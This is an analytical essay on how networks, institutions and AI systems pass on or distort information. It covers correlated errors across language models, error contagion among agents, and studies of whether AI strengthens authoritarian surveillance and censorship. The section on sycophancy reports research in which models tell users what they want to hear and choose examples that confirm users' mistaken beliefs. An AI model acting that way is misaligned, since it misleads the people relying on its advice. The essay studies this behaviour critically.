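The people around the centre behaved differently from Leavitt's edge students, who mostly accepted the answer they received. This is probably because a single card told Leavitt's students almost nothing about the answer, while each of these participants had a hint and therefore an opinion. Local knowledge can make people less likely to accept what others tell them, whether it is right or wrong.

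Spreading the connections out did not always help. Two tightly connected groups of nine with only a few links between them did as well as a fully connected network when most hints were right, but often failed when the hints were almost evenly split between right and wrong. The fully connected network did best overall, but even there people gave too little weight to others' guesses.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

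In the formal models of review, a second reviewer is worth much less if it errs on the same cases as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

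Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is that developers are converging on similar data and methods. Another is that strong models miss only the hardest questions, and many of those may have one especially tempting wrong answer. If so, human experts might also choose those answers, and a comparison with random guessing would exaggerate how unusual the models are.

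AI models from different suppliers can make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A ministry that bought one for its caseworkers and the other for its auditors might mistakenly think its audits were independent checks.

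Earlier and later tests also found that models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

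That is a very small gain from combining 15 models. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99 percent of questions. For 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote couldn't show which model was right.

These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer, so they can't be inserted directly into the formulas for two reviewers. When a caseworker and an auditor can only approve or refuse a claim, they always agree if both are wrong, so the formulas depend on how often both are wrong about the same claim. The majority vote's weak result is better evidence of that, because a majority usually fails only when many models miss the same question.

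Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The grader understated the accuracy of models stronger than itself. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. An audit office that used one model to check another in this way would lack the independent answers it needs.

In a simulated job market, each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Part of this difference is harmless, since an unqualified person should be near the bottom of every list. The simulation shows how consistent the models are, but it does not measure how many of the excluded applicants deserved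 an interview.

### How mistakes spread among connected agents

Developers increasingly connect AI agents, models that carry out tasks and exchange messages, to divide up work or have them criticise each other's answers. A benefits ministry might have one agent read a claimant's payslips, a second calculate the income and a third decide the claim. Whether the group catches a misread payslip depends on how the agents pass messages and how readily they abandon a wrong answer.

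*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error in such a group like an infection. Its simplest equation, which works best while few agents hold the error, is

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t).

Here s(t) lists the probability that each agent holds the error in round t, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table of who hears from whom. β is the rate at which an agent picks up the error from a neighbour, and δ is the rate at which it drops the error. The error dies out if δ is larger than β times the largest eigenvalue of A, which measures how effectively the connections keep an error circulating.

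Among ten agents with two-way links, this number is about 1.9 for a chain, 3 for a star and 9 for a fully connected group. If β is 0.05, agents must drop errors at a rate above about 10 percent a round in the chain, 15 percent in the star and 45 percent in the fully connected group. The network's shape and its capacity for correction are separate terms in the equation, so an institution can change either. But β may change with the connections, because an agent that hears nine colleagues may give each less weight.

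*From Spark to Fire* compared the full version of this model with real groups of language-model agents and found that its curves fitted well. Errors quickly saturated groups that were densely connected or had a hub and built up more slowly where communication was decentralised.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the chain. Agents tracked a quantity over many steps, and each step added a small random error. In the chain, a single agent updated the quantity at each step, so every error carried into the next calculation. In the star and in a mesh of interlinked agents, the group averaged several estimates at each step. The chain accumulated 1.77 times as much error as the star and 1.69 times as much as the mesh.

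Averaging k independent estimates divides the typical error by √k, so averaging four should halve it, making the chain's typical error twice as large as the average's. The measured ratios were close to 2. But if the four agents' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the predicted ratio would fall to about 1.2. Copies of one model may make independent arithmetic errors but misinterpret a benefit rule in the same way, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

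The two studies reach different conclusions about the chain because they measured different problems. A chain slows down a false claim that starts with one agent, since the claim has to pass through everyone in turn, but it also gives the agents no chance to average out small mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats this conflict mathematically, examining when a group of a given size can be reliable in normal operation and still keep errors from spreading. It also notes that changing the connections changes how many messages the agents send, unless the designer fixes a budget, so a denser group may do better just because it did more work.

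According to the same paper, earlier studies found that debate among agents did not consistently beat simpler methods such as voting. An experiment called Agent Smith showed that a malicious input could spread from agent to agent as they interacted in random pairs.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The "yes man" in the previous section had to guess his boss's opinion, but people often reveal their opinion when they ask a chatbot a question.

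A sycophantic model can mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers", but a user believes it is "three numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic model offers examples that fit the user's belief, such as 4, 6, 8 and 10, 12, 14. Both examples also obey the real rule, so they are accurate but seem to confirm the user's mistake. Examples picked at random from the real rule would soon include something like 3, 11, 40, which refutes the user's belief.

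Even a perfectly logical user would be misled if they wrongly assumed that the model picked its examples without regard to what they believed. If the narrow rule allows only a tenth as many sequences as the real one, each example that fits both multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by ten. After three examples, a user who started with even odds would favor the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1.

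In the experiment, 105 people used a GPT model with its default behaviour, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small, and the standard deviation of 22.7 implies that many people became less confident. Unlike users of the sycophantic model, people who saw random sequences had to deal with numbers that contradicted their expectations.

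*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined personal conflicts in two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. Some participants read a model's response to an imagined dispute, while others discussed a real dispute of their own with a model over eight rounds. A model that took the participant's side made people less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the comparison response followed what most people thought, so part of the effect may come simply from giving people different advice. But the danger is also that such advice sways people, since the participants evidently did not discount the flattery enough.

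The long-term effects are more speculative. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that people who get used to constant approval may reflect less and become worse at correcting themselves. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment to measure such a decline.

A leader with a sycophantic adviser would learn little from the adviser's approval. Suppose half of a minister's plans are good, and she consults a reviewer who approves 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. His approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 to 73 percent. If she instead consults a model that approves 98 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones, its approval raises the chance only to 52 percent, though she may feel much surer. The model's rare objections would still be useful, since 83 percent of the plans it rejected would be bad.

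The results from Becker and Agranov suggest why this could matter more for a leader than for a private user. A central person's mistake can mislead a whole network, and central people already cling to their own opinions. Agranov's networks did better when the person at the centre started with no opinion. A sycophantic model would do the opposite by giving a leader more reasons to believe what she already believed. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave the central person such a model.

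A boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion from her adviser, which is easier to do with a chatbot than with a person. A minister can describe a plan as someone else's, ask for the best case against it, or ask again in a new conversation that has no record of her view. This takes almost no effort, but a leader who doesn't want objections won't do it.

### Careers, coercion and time

Early researchers knew that such groups were much simpler than real offices. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a 1955 article by Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon, describes the laboratory task as a prototype of work in government and business, but without the complexities of large organizations.

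One of those complexities is that people's careers can depend on what they report. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, a wrong guess cost at most $15, and more than 92 percent of first guesses matched the private hint. The centre failed despite receiving honest reports. Officials in the Great Leap Forward could lose much more by reporting a poor harvest, and their reports were far less honest. If people at the edge of a network also have reason to lie, the experimental results probably make centralised networks look better than they are.

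Nobody in the laboratory could punish dissent, either. Leavitt once ran his chain with graduate students who knew him, and the two at the ends became so frustrated that they pulled down the partition between them and talked aloud against his orders. The undergraduates, mostly strangers to him, were better behaved. Leavitt thought the graduate students felt freer to show their anger. In a dictatorship, people at the edge of the network have similar reasons to get around the official channels but face much greater danger if they do, so their obedience is weak evidence that the network works.

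The sessions were also short, at about 50 minutes for Leavitt's groups and 90 for Agranov's. Over several years, a decentralised group might develop the routine that Leavitt's circle groups never found. A centralised group might replace a poor leader, or the leader might remove people who disagreed. The experimenters also assigned the central position without regard to ability, while a real institution chooses whom to promote, whether for accuracy or obedience.

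## Measured evidence on whether the truth reaches an authoritarian centre

Officials in an authoritarian state often have strong reasons to lie. Researchers can measure how much they distort their reports only by comparing them with records the officials did not control, such as satellite images, a leaked email archive and automatic pollution monitors. This matters to the dispute over AI because a program that learns from distorted reports reproduces the distortion, while one with its own source of facts might avoid it.

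### The case that AI deepens a dictator's errors

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will mislead authoritarian governments. They write that AI can undermine such regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

Farrell (2023) restated the argument in a blog post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Officials have a reason to manipulate statistics that affect their careers. Machine learning does not remove that incentive, so a program trained on those statistics learns the manipulated version. Bias in such programs can also perpetuate itself. Farrell expects this to be much worse in authoritarian states, because people there have far fewer ways to criticise the results openly.

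Suppose a government trains a program on past corruption cases to decide where to send its inspectors. One governor has powerful friends, so few cases from his province reached court. The program ranks the province as clean, and the inspectors go elsewhere. They find corruption where they look, so the next year's data make the governor's province look even cleaner. A newspaper or opposition party could expose the pattern if the country had one willing to take the risk.

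Responding to Harari's 2018 essay, Farrell objects that a bigger database is little help to a dictator if the people who fill it have reasons to lie. He admits that the 2022 essay made "plausibility claims" without testing them. The argument's importance depends on how large the distortion is and whether a government can get around it.

### Growth figures checked from space

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the economic growth that governments report with the growth of night-time light in satellite images. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and the Becker Friedman Institute notes in a summary of the same title that governments can hardly manipulate it.

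Martinez estimated the percentage by which reported output rises when night-time light rises by 1 percent. If all governments were equally honest and their economies were alike, this percentage should not depend on the type of government. It is larger in authoritarian countries, and Martinez concludes that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. If a democracy reports growth of 4 percent, an autocracy with the same true growth would report about 5.4 percent. Over twenty years, an economy grows by 119 percent at the first rate and by 186 percent at the second.

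In an earlier draft, Martinez found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain why autocracies report more output for each unit of light. The gap was also larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. This timing is good evidence of deliberate exaggeration, because an approaching election does not reduce the amount of light a factory needs.

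Democratic governments overstate growth too. In a working paper that also used night-time lights, Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that when these governments overstated growth by about 1 percent, voters' stated support for them later rose by about 0.5 percent.

A ruler may still know that a published figure is false, since he may have ordered the exaggeration himself. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because his province's output figures were unreliable. Martinez's result is a good reason to distrust an AI system that learns from an autocracy's official statistics, but it does not show what the autocracy's leaders know.

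### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses leaked emails to show what one level of government in China kept from the next. The emails, leaked in December 2014, came from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a south-central prefecture, the level between a county and a province. The department summarised residents' online complaints in regular reports and sent only some of those reports to the province. From January to November 2014, it recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and passed on 590 of them.

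Pan and Chen read each complaint and recorded whom it accused of corruption, violence or other wrongdoing. They also distinguished counties with strong ties to the prefecture's leaders, where at least two of those leaders had been born or had worked, from counties with weaker ties or none.

| Who stood accused | Complaints recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent | Share of all accusations recorded | Share of accusations the province saw |
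|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The prefecture** | 78 | 17 | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| **Counties with ties to its leaders** | 187 | 71 | 38% | 47% | 46% |
| **Other counties** | 136 | 68 | 50% | 34% | 44% |

(The paper's text gives the first share as 31 percent, but its counts give 22 percent.) Among all complaints that did not accuse the prefecture, 43 percent were passed upward.

A program that the province trained on these reports would underestimate the prefecture's share of the accusations by almost half and overestimate that of the counties with no friends in the prefecture's leadership. Ten times as many reports of the same kind would not correct either error.

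The complaints the department forwarded to the provincial office were real, so it could claim to have done its job, which made its omissions hard to punish. The prefecture's leaders, not the provincial office, decided whether the department's head was promoted. The department's selection also made the public seem more content, because it was 51 percentage points more likely to forward the most positively worded complaints than the most negative ones.

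The evidence comes from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen cannot prove that the emails are genuine, although the archive's size and complexity make a fake unlikely. The province may also have learned things by telephone or through other offices. Pan and Chen reply that if the province had been fully informed by other means, concealing complaints would have been riskier and therefore less likely. They consider the prefecture fairly typical because leaders had similar prospects of promotion in 45 of the 54 other prefectures they sampled. Their use of promotion prospects to measure ambition comes from Kung and Chen's disputed famine study, but the counts in the table do not depend on this measure.

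These data also support the opposing view, that AI could plausibly help the centre. The residents had already told the truth in public, and the obstacle was the office between them and the province. About 84 percent of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture could not censor, and most of them stayed online, so the province could have read them without asking anyone. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that it would take 2,080 hours, roughly a working year for one person, to find the strikes mentioned on the social media site Weibo over three years. A language model could do such reading much faster.

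Provincial officials would have to want the information, though. Pan and Chen point out that a superior who lacks the means to check may prefer not to try, and plead ignorance if a scandal breaks. Other superiors may share in the corruption.

### Air monitors that bypassed local officials

China's air-quality data offer better evidence that a centre can bypass its own officials to get accurate information. Cities used to count and report their own "blue sky days". According to *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a set of ABFER conference slides, researchers found that the cities' readings bunched suspiciously at the blue-sky cut-off. From 2013 the government built about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations across 367 cities.

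Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared pollution readings just before and just after the day on which monitoring became automatic. Weather and traffic seldom change sharply on the very day a city changes its equipment, so a jump on that date most likely comes from the new way of measuring. In 654 such comparisons, the reported concentration of PM10, inhalable particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. The old reports had therefore left out about a quarter of the pollution. (The figure matches Martinez's only by coincidence, since his 35 percent is a proportion of yearly growth.)

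In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues reported that poorer cities and more polluted cities had understated pollution more. Bad instruments might explain part of this, especially in poor cities, and the researchers describe the old data as both biased and imperfect. But instruments that were merely bad would presumably overstate pollution about as often as they understated it.

The new figures also reached the public. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old reports had kept many of them from protecting themselves.

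The monitors supplied a large body of politically sensitive data that local officials had not filtered, which Farrell assumes an authoritarian government cannot easily get. The monitors were not AI, but a program trained on their readings would start from much more accurate data than one trained on the old reports.

### How officials regained influence over the monitors

The central government judged city leaders partly on air quality, and they soon found ways to interfere with the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near the stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out again when the readings fell too low to be credible.

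In 2016 the central government therefore handed the monitoring stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces so that none would grow close to local officials. But a city could still buy other goods and services from the firm that ran its monitors. Fisman and colleagues found that after the reform, the probability that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The reform had this effect only in cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion.

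After a city signed a contract of this kind, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities where collusion occurred. Those cities also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station.

These contracts show how someone can win over the people who maintain a machine without touching the machine. Satellite readings exposed the collusion because they did not pass through the firms. An AI system that compared satellite and station data might have detected the gap, but one that used only station data would have shown the air getting better.

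### Why opinion is harder to measure than air

Unlike the amount of dust in the air, what people say often depends on who is observing. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for people's habit of publicly saying what is safe instead of what they believe.

Suppose 10 percent of people in a survey admit that they dislike a policy. Perhaps 20 percent dislike it and half of them dare to say so, or perhaps 80 percent dislike it and only one in eight dares. The survey result is the same in both cases, and asking ten times as many people would not show which is true. The automatic stations gave a second figure for air pollution, but no instrument gives one for opinion. A government can try to infer opinions from what people buy or where they travel, but people who suspect this can change those habits too.

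Authoritarian governments know about this problem. As Farrell notes, they quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. They want to know what the public thinks without letting citizens learn how many others agree with them, because people who discover that others share their anger may act on it. In East Germany and Tunisia, hidden discontent helped turn a crisis into the fall of the regime.

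One reader of Farrell's post objected that China's government has stayed in power since 1949 and does not need especially good data on what its subjects think. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects ignorance to bring a regime down, since a government may misjudge its people for decades, and harm many of them as a result, without losing power.

### A test of a real censorship model

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data an AI censor needs, which he calls the authoritarian data problem. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge posts' political sensitivity.

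Yang found that the AI's decisions became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but it improved significantly when he added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had discussed similar subjects without Chinese censorship.

The source of the data can matter more than the amount, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one post in 1,000 on an uncensored foreign site makes a certain accusation against the leadership, but only one in 5 million does on a censored domestic site, because of fear and deletion. Then 10 million domestic posts would contain two examples for the program to learn from and 100 million would contain 20, while one million foreign posts would contain 1,000.

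An earlier abstract of the paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributed the larger drop during crises to people revealing their true preferences. The latest abstract omits this explanation. A simpler one is that a crisis brings new subjects and new words, so a program trained on older posts would probably do worse in a free country too. That would not explain the more important result, that accuracy also falls as repression increases.

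The experiment measured how well a program recognises posts that a censor would want to remove, which is only indirect evidence of how well a government understands its people. The result may also understate how useful such programs are. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a commercial censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which does not require it to judge every post correctly.

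Farrell and Yang draw opposite conclusions from Yang's result about foreign data. Farrell sees a hidden weakness, because authoritarian governments depend on freer societies for accurate information. Yang (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, sees an advantage, because autocracies can collect data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has tainted. Yang's reading seems stronger, because dependence is a weakness only if someone can cut off the information, and free societies can't easily withhold what their people post in public.

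However, the foreign supply is an imperfect substitute. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people on Chinese sites use puns, homophones and euphemisms that may not resemble what people write abroad. He therefore advises Chinese users of Western sites to write as plainly as possible, so that they do not give censors examples of coded speech. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with an interest in encouraging dissidents, but the censorship process he describes is consistent with this difficulty, since software does the first scan and human reviewers still make the final judgment, particularly in ambiguous cases.

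### Large language models and censored text

Yang's argument is about programs that learn to recognise dissent from past posts. His latest abstract reports the same pattern as the 2023 one and does not mention large language models. These models could well weaken the result, because developers train them on text from around the world, including uncensored writing in Chinese, which is close to the kind of data that helped in Yang's experiment. A censor can also give such a model a written instruction, for example to flag any criticism of a lockdown, however indirect, without supplying thousands of examples.

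The censor still has to know what to look for. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts that people protesting against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022 held up blank placards, which contained no forbidden words. A censor could add blank paper to the instructions within minutes, but only after someone had noticed what it meant.

Recognising written dissent is easier than finding out what silent people think. Training on the world's text can make the second task harder, because governments wrote or edited some of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that language models' training data included media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. When they trained an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, further on such media, its answers about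 China's leaders and political institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered questions about these subjects more positively in Chinese than in English.

The pattern extends beyond China. An audit of four models with 6,051 prompts across 37 countries found that they tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English (Fortune, 2026). Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only a correlation, but their retraining experiment is direct evidence that state media can change a model's answers. Two of the four audited models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

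Censorship affects AI training data partly through quantity. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. China bans Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition has about 1.3 million entries, while Baidu Baike, a government-backed alternative, has over 27 million. A developer who weighted every entry equally would train a model on about twenty Baidu Baike entries for each one from Wikipedia.

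This could create the kind of spiral that Farrell, Newman and Wallace described. Suppose a ministry announces that farmers welcome its land reform, and hundreds of websites reprint the claim. A model trained on those pages will tend to repeat it. An official at the ministry who then asks the model what farmers think may mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

Waight and colleagues tested the answers that ordinary users receive, so it is unknown whether officials would be so easily misled. A government could also partly protect itself by giving its analysts a model trained on foreign text that it forbids its citizens to read. But the analysts would still report to the same people. In the prefecture Pan and Chen studied, an analyst who learned that residents were furious with local leaders would still need those leaders' approval to be promoted.

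## Measured evidence on whether AI strengthens authoritarian control

A government's control, meaning its ability to prevent or defeat challenges to its rule, is separate from how well informed it is. If the police know who is printing opposition leaflets, they can stop the printing without knowing how many people dislike the president.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial-recognition software helps the Chinese police suppress unrest. (Cao, Li and Yue's study of a censorship system has the same title.) From a database of world news reports, they collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 firms that make such software. A city police department in Heilongjiang province, for example,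 ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

Local police bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after unrest. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy the software. Police also bought more after unrest that the weather helped predict, which suggests that the unrest caused the additional purchases.

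It is harder to tell whether facial recognition software prevents unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in places with more and less of the software when the weather favoured protest. For example, if such weather usually brought eight extra incidents but only six in a city with more software, the software might have prevented the other two.

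When the police's stock of software was one standard deviation larger (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ), the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras, the effect was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference. This last result makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because well-run cities have both more technology and less unrest.

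The main estimate is fairly uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, though it passes the usual 5 percent test once the analysis accounts for population. It also concerns flare-ups, not total unrest. In average weather, places with more software had almost as much unrest as others. That may only reflect where the police chose to buy the software, but it leaves the effect on total unrest unknown.

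Another possible problem is that a city with strong police might keep protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the technology appears "effective in chilling unrest". In the paper, he and his colleagues avoid attributing most of China's political stability to AI.

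### What the contracts did for the firms

The police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from police in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting.

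Political connections are probably not the whole explanation for such gains, because firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places generally gained less. Police contracts can give a firm large amounts of data, such as video of faces, which it can use to develop products for shops and banks as well.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy software, the purchases help firms improve it, and better software helps police prevent unrest. Goldfarb, the economist who argued that AI could decentralise firms, told MIT News that the paper documents a positive feedback loop.

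The study's evidence for each link is stronger than its evidence for the whole loop. It does not test whether the software that firms developed after a police contract suppresses unrest better than their earlier software. Its product counts also give minor tools the same weight as major advances, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the products were small inventions. They could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields.

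### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A government that cannot tell its few determined opponents from the many people who only complain may try to keep everyone content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance removes this incentive. Suppose 10,000 people in a county are unhappy but only 50 of them would organise a protest. If local leaders don't know who the 50 are, they might build clinics and raise pensions so that the other 9,950 don't join in. Once they can identify the 50, it is cheaper to arrest them.

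Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures had completed this stage by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose about 4 to 12 percent more in the counties that had the system early, depending on the method.

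A later stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared them with other counties using a list of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Each pilot county made roughly 0.1 more political arrests a year, a large increase given an average of only 0.13. Across all 660, that is about 60 extra recorded arrests a year. Human rights groups compiled much of the information behind the list and probably missed many cases.

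Welfare spending grew more slowly where the first stage was complete. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so money moved to the police could not explain all of it. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly in the camera counties, but the numbers of welfare centres and pupils showed no clear change.

Xu also treats smaller grain and cotton harvests as a sign that these counties gave farmers less support. This is weaker evidence, since a county that installs street cameras may also be losing farmland to urban development.

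By 2017, pilot counties were making no more political arrests than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that the remaining ones may have learned to hide. Control would be nearly complete in the first case but weaker in the second, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. For the same reason, a rise in arrests shows that repression has increased, but not that a government is more secure.

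Even so, Xu's conclusion that better information makes citizens of dictatorships worse off is a useful warning. The Golden Shield Project mainly helped China's government identify people who might cause trouble, whereas a complaints line helps a dictatorship find out what is wrong.

### Evidence since those studies

Both studies cover older technology. Xu's arrest records end in 2017, and the contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019. The systems matched faces, identity numbers and keywords, whereas a current language model can summarise years of a person's messages. This ability probably makes surveillance more useful than it was in these studies, but newer measurements are scarce.

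Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protest in China and has recorded increasing public dissent even as digital surveillance has expanded. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without the surveillance. A raw count can't show whether this is true, so the comparison based on weather is still valuable despite its age.

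The subject of a protest matters too. Many of the protests Carrozza and colleagues describe are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. A government can tolerate hundreds of these, and even learn from them which local officials are causing anger, while arresting anyone who tries to unite them into a national movement.

### The calibration dilemma

The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. Any program that scores people for risk needs a cut-off above which it flags them. Lowering the cut-off catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

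The problem of false positives is worst when real opponents are rare. Suppose a million people include 100 real opponents, and a program correctly classifies 99 percent of the opponents and 99 percent of everyone else. It catches 99 of the 100 opponents, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about one in every 102 people it flags is a real opponent.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI cannot remove the trade-off. They also claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, but the number of innocent people flagged depends heavily on the program's accuracy. If it were right 99.99 percent of the time, it would flag only about 100 innocent people.

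In a simple model of how accuracy affects the choice of cut-off, innocent people's scores follow a bell curve, and threats' scores follow another of the same width but with a higher average. In the example above, the two averages are about 4.65 standard deviations apart. A better program might separate them by 6. The government can then set the cut-off according to how many innocent people it is willing to flag.

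| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught by the original program | Threats caught by the better program |
|---|---|---|
| **9,999** | 99 | Nearly 100 |
| **1,000** | 94 | Nearly 100 |
| **100** | 82 | 99 |

A government that wants to flag only 100 innocent people has to miss 18 of the 100 threats with the original program, but only one with the better program. The better program doesn't remove the dilemma, but it makes it small enough that few rulers would worry about it.

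### A second test

A government can reduce false alarms without a better program by checking the first one's results. Suppose police run a different test, also right 99 percent of the time, on the 10,098 people flagged. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it leaves about 98 threats and 100 innocent people. A third independent test would leave about 97 threats and one innocent person.

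These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent. The following results come from applying the formula for two reviewers with correlated errors equally to threats and to everyone else.

| Correlation between the two tests | Threats flagged by both | Innocent people flagged by both |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 98 | 100 |
| **0.1** | 98 | 1,090 |
| **0.3** | 98 | 3,070 |
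| **0.6** | 99 | 6,039 |
| **1** | 99 | 9,999 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two tests' errors leaves eleven times as many innocent people on the list as independent errors would. At a correlation of 0.6, the second test clears only about 40 percent of the people the first one wrongly flagged.

Real tests of political loyalty would probably make correlated errors. Two programs that read the same phone records will both flag a woman who often calls an exile, even if the exile is her brother and they talk about their mother. Checking her bank records may not clear her, because her brother also sends money. Kim and colleagues found that AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so adding a model from a second company would help less than it seems. A human analyst who sees the program's score before opening the file is not fully independent of the program either.

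Police can check an AI system's output against an independent source much more easily when they only want to know who someone is. If a camera at a station matches a traveller to a photograph on a wanted list, an officer can check his identity card, which will usually expose a mistake caused by a similar face. Police have no comparable record to check when a system predicts whether a man will organise a protest next year.

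Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly accept that AI can help a state find people it already suspects, but they think it is far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions. The Golden Shield Project's alerts about blacklisted petitioners track people the state already suspects, and much police facial recognition presumably does too. So the dilemma is a good argument against claims that AI can predict dissent, but it gives little reason to doubt the effects that Xu and Beraja measured.

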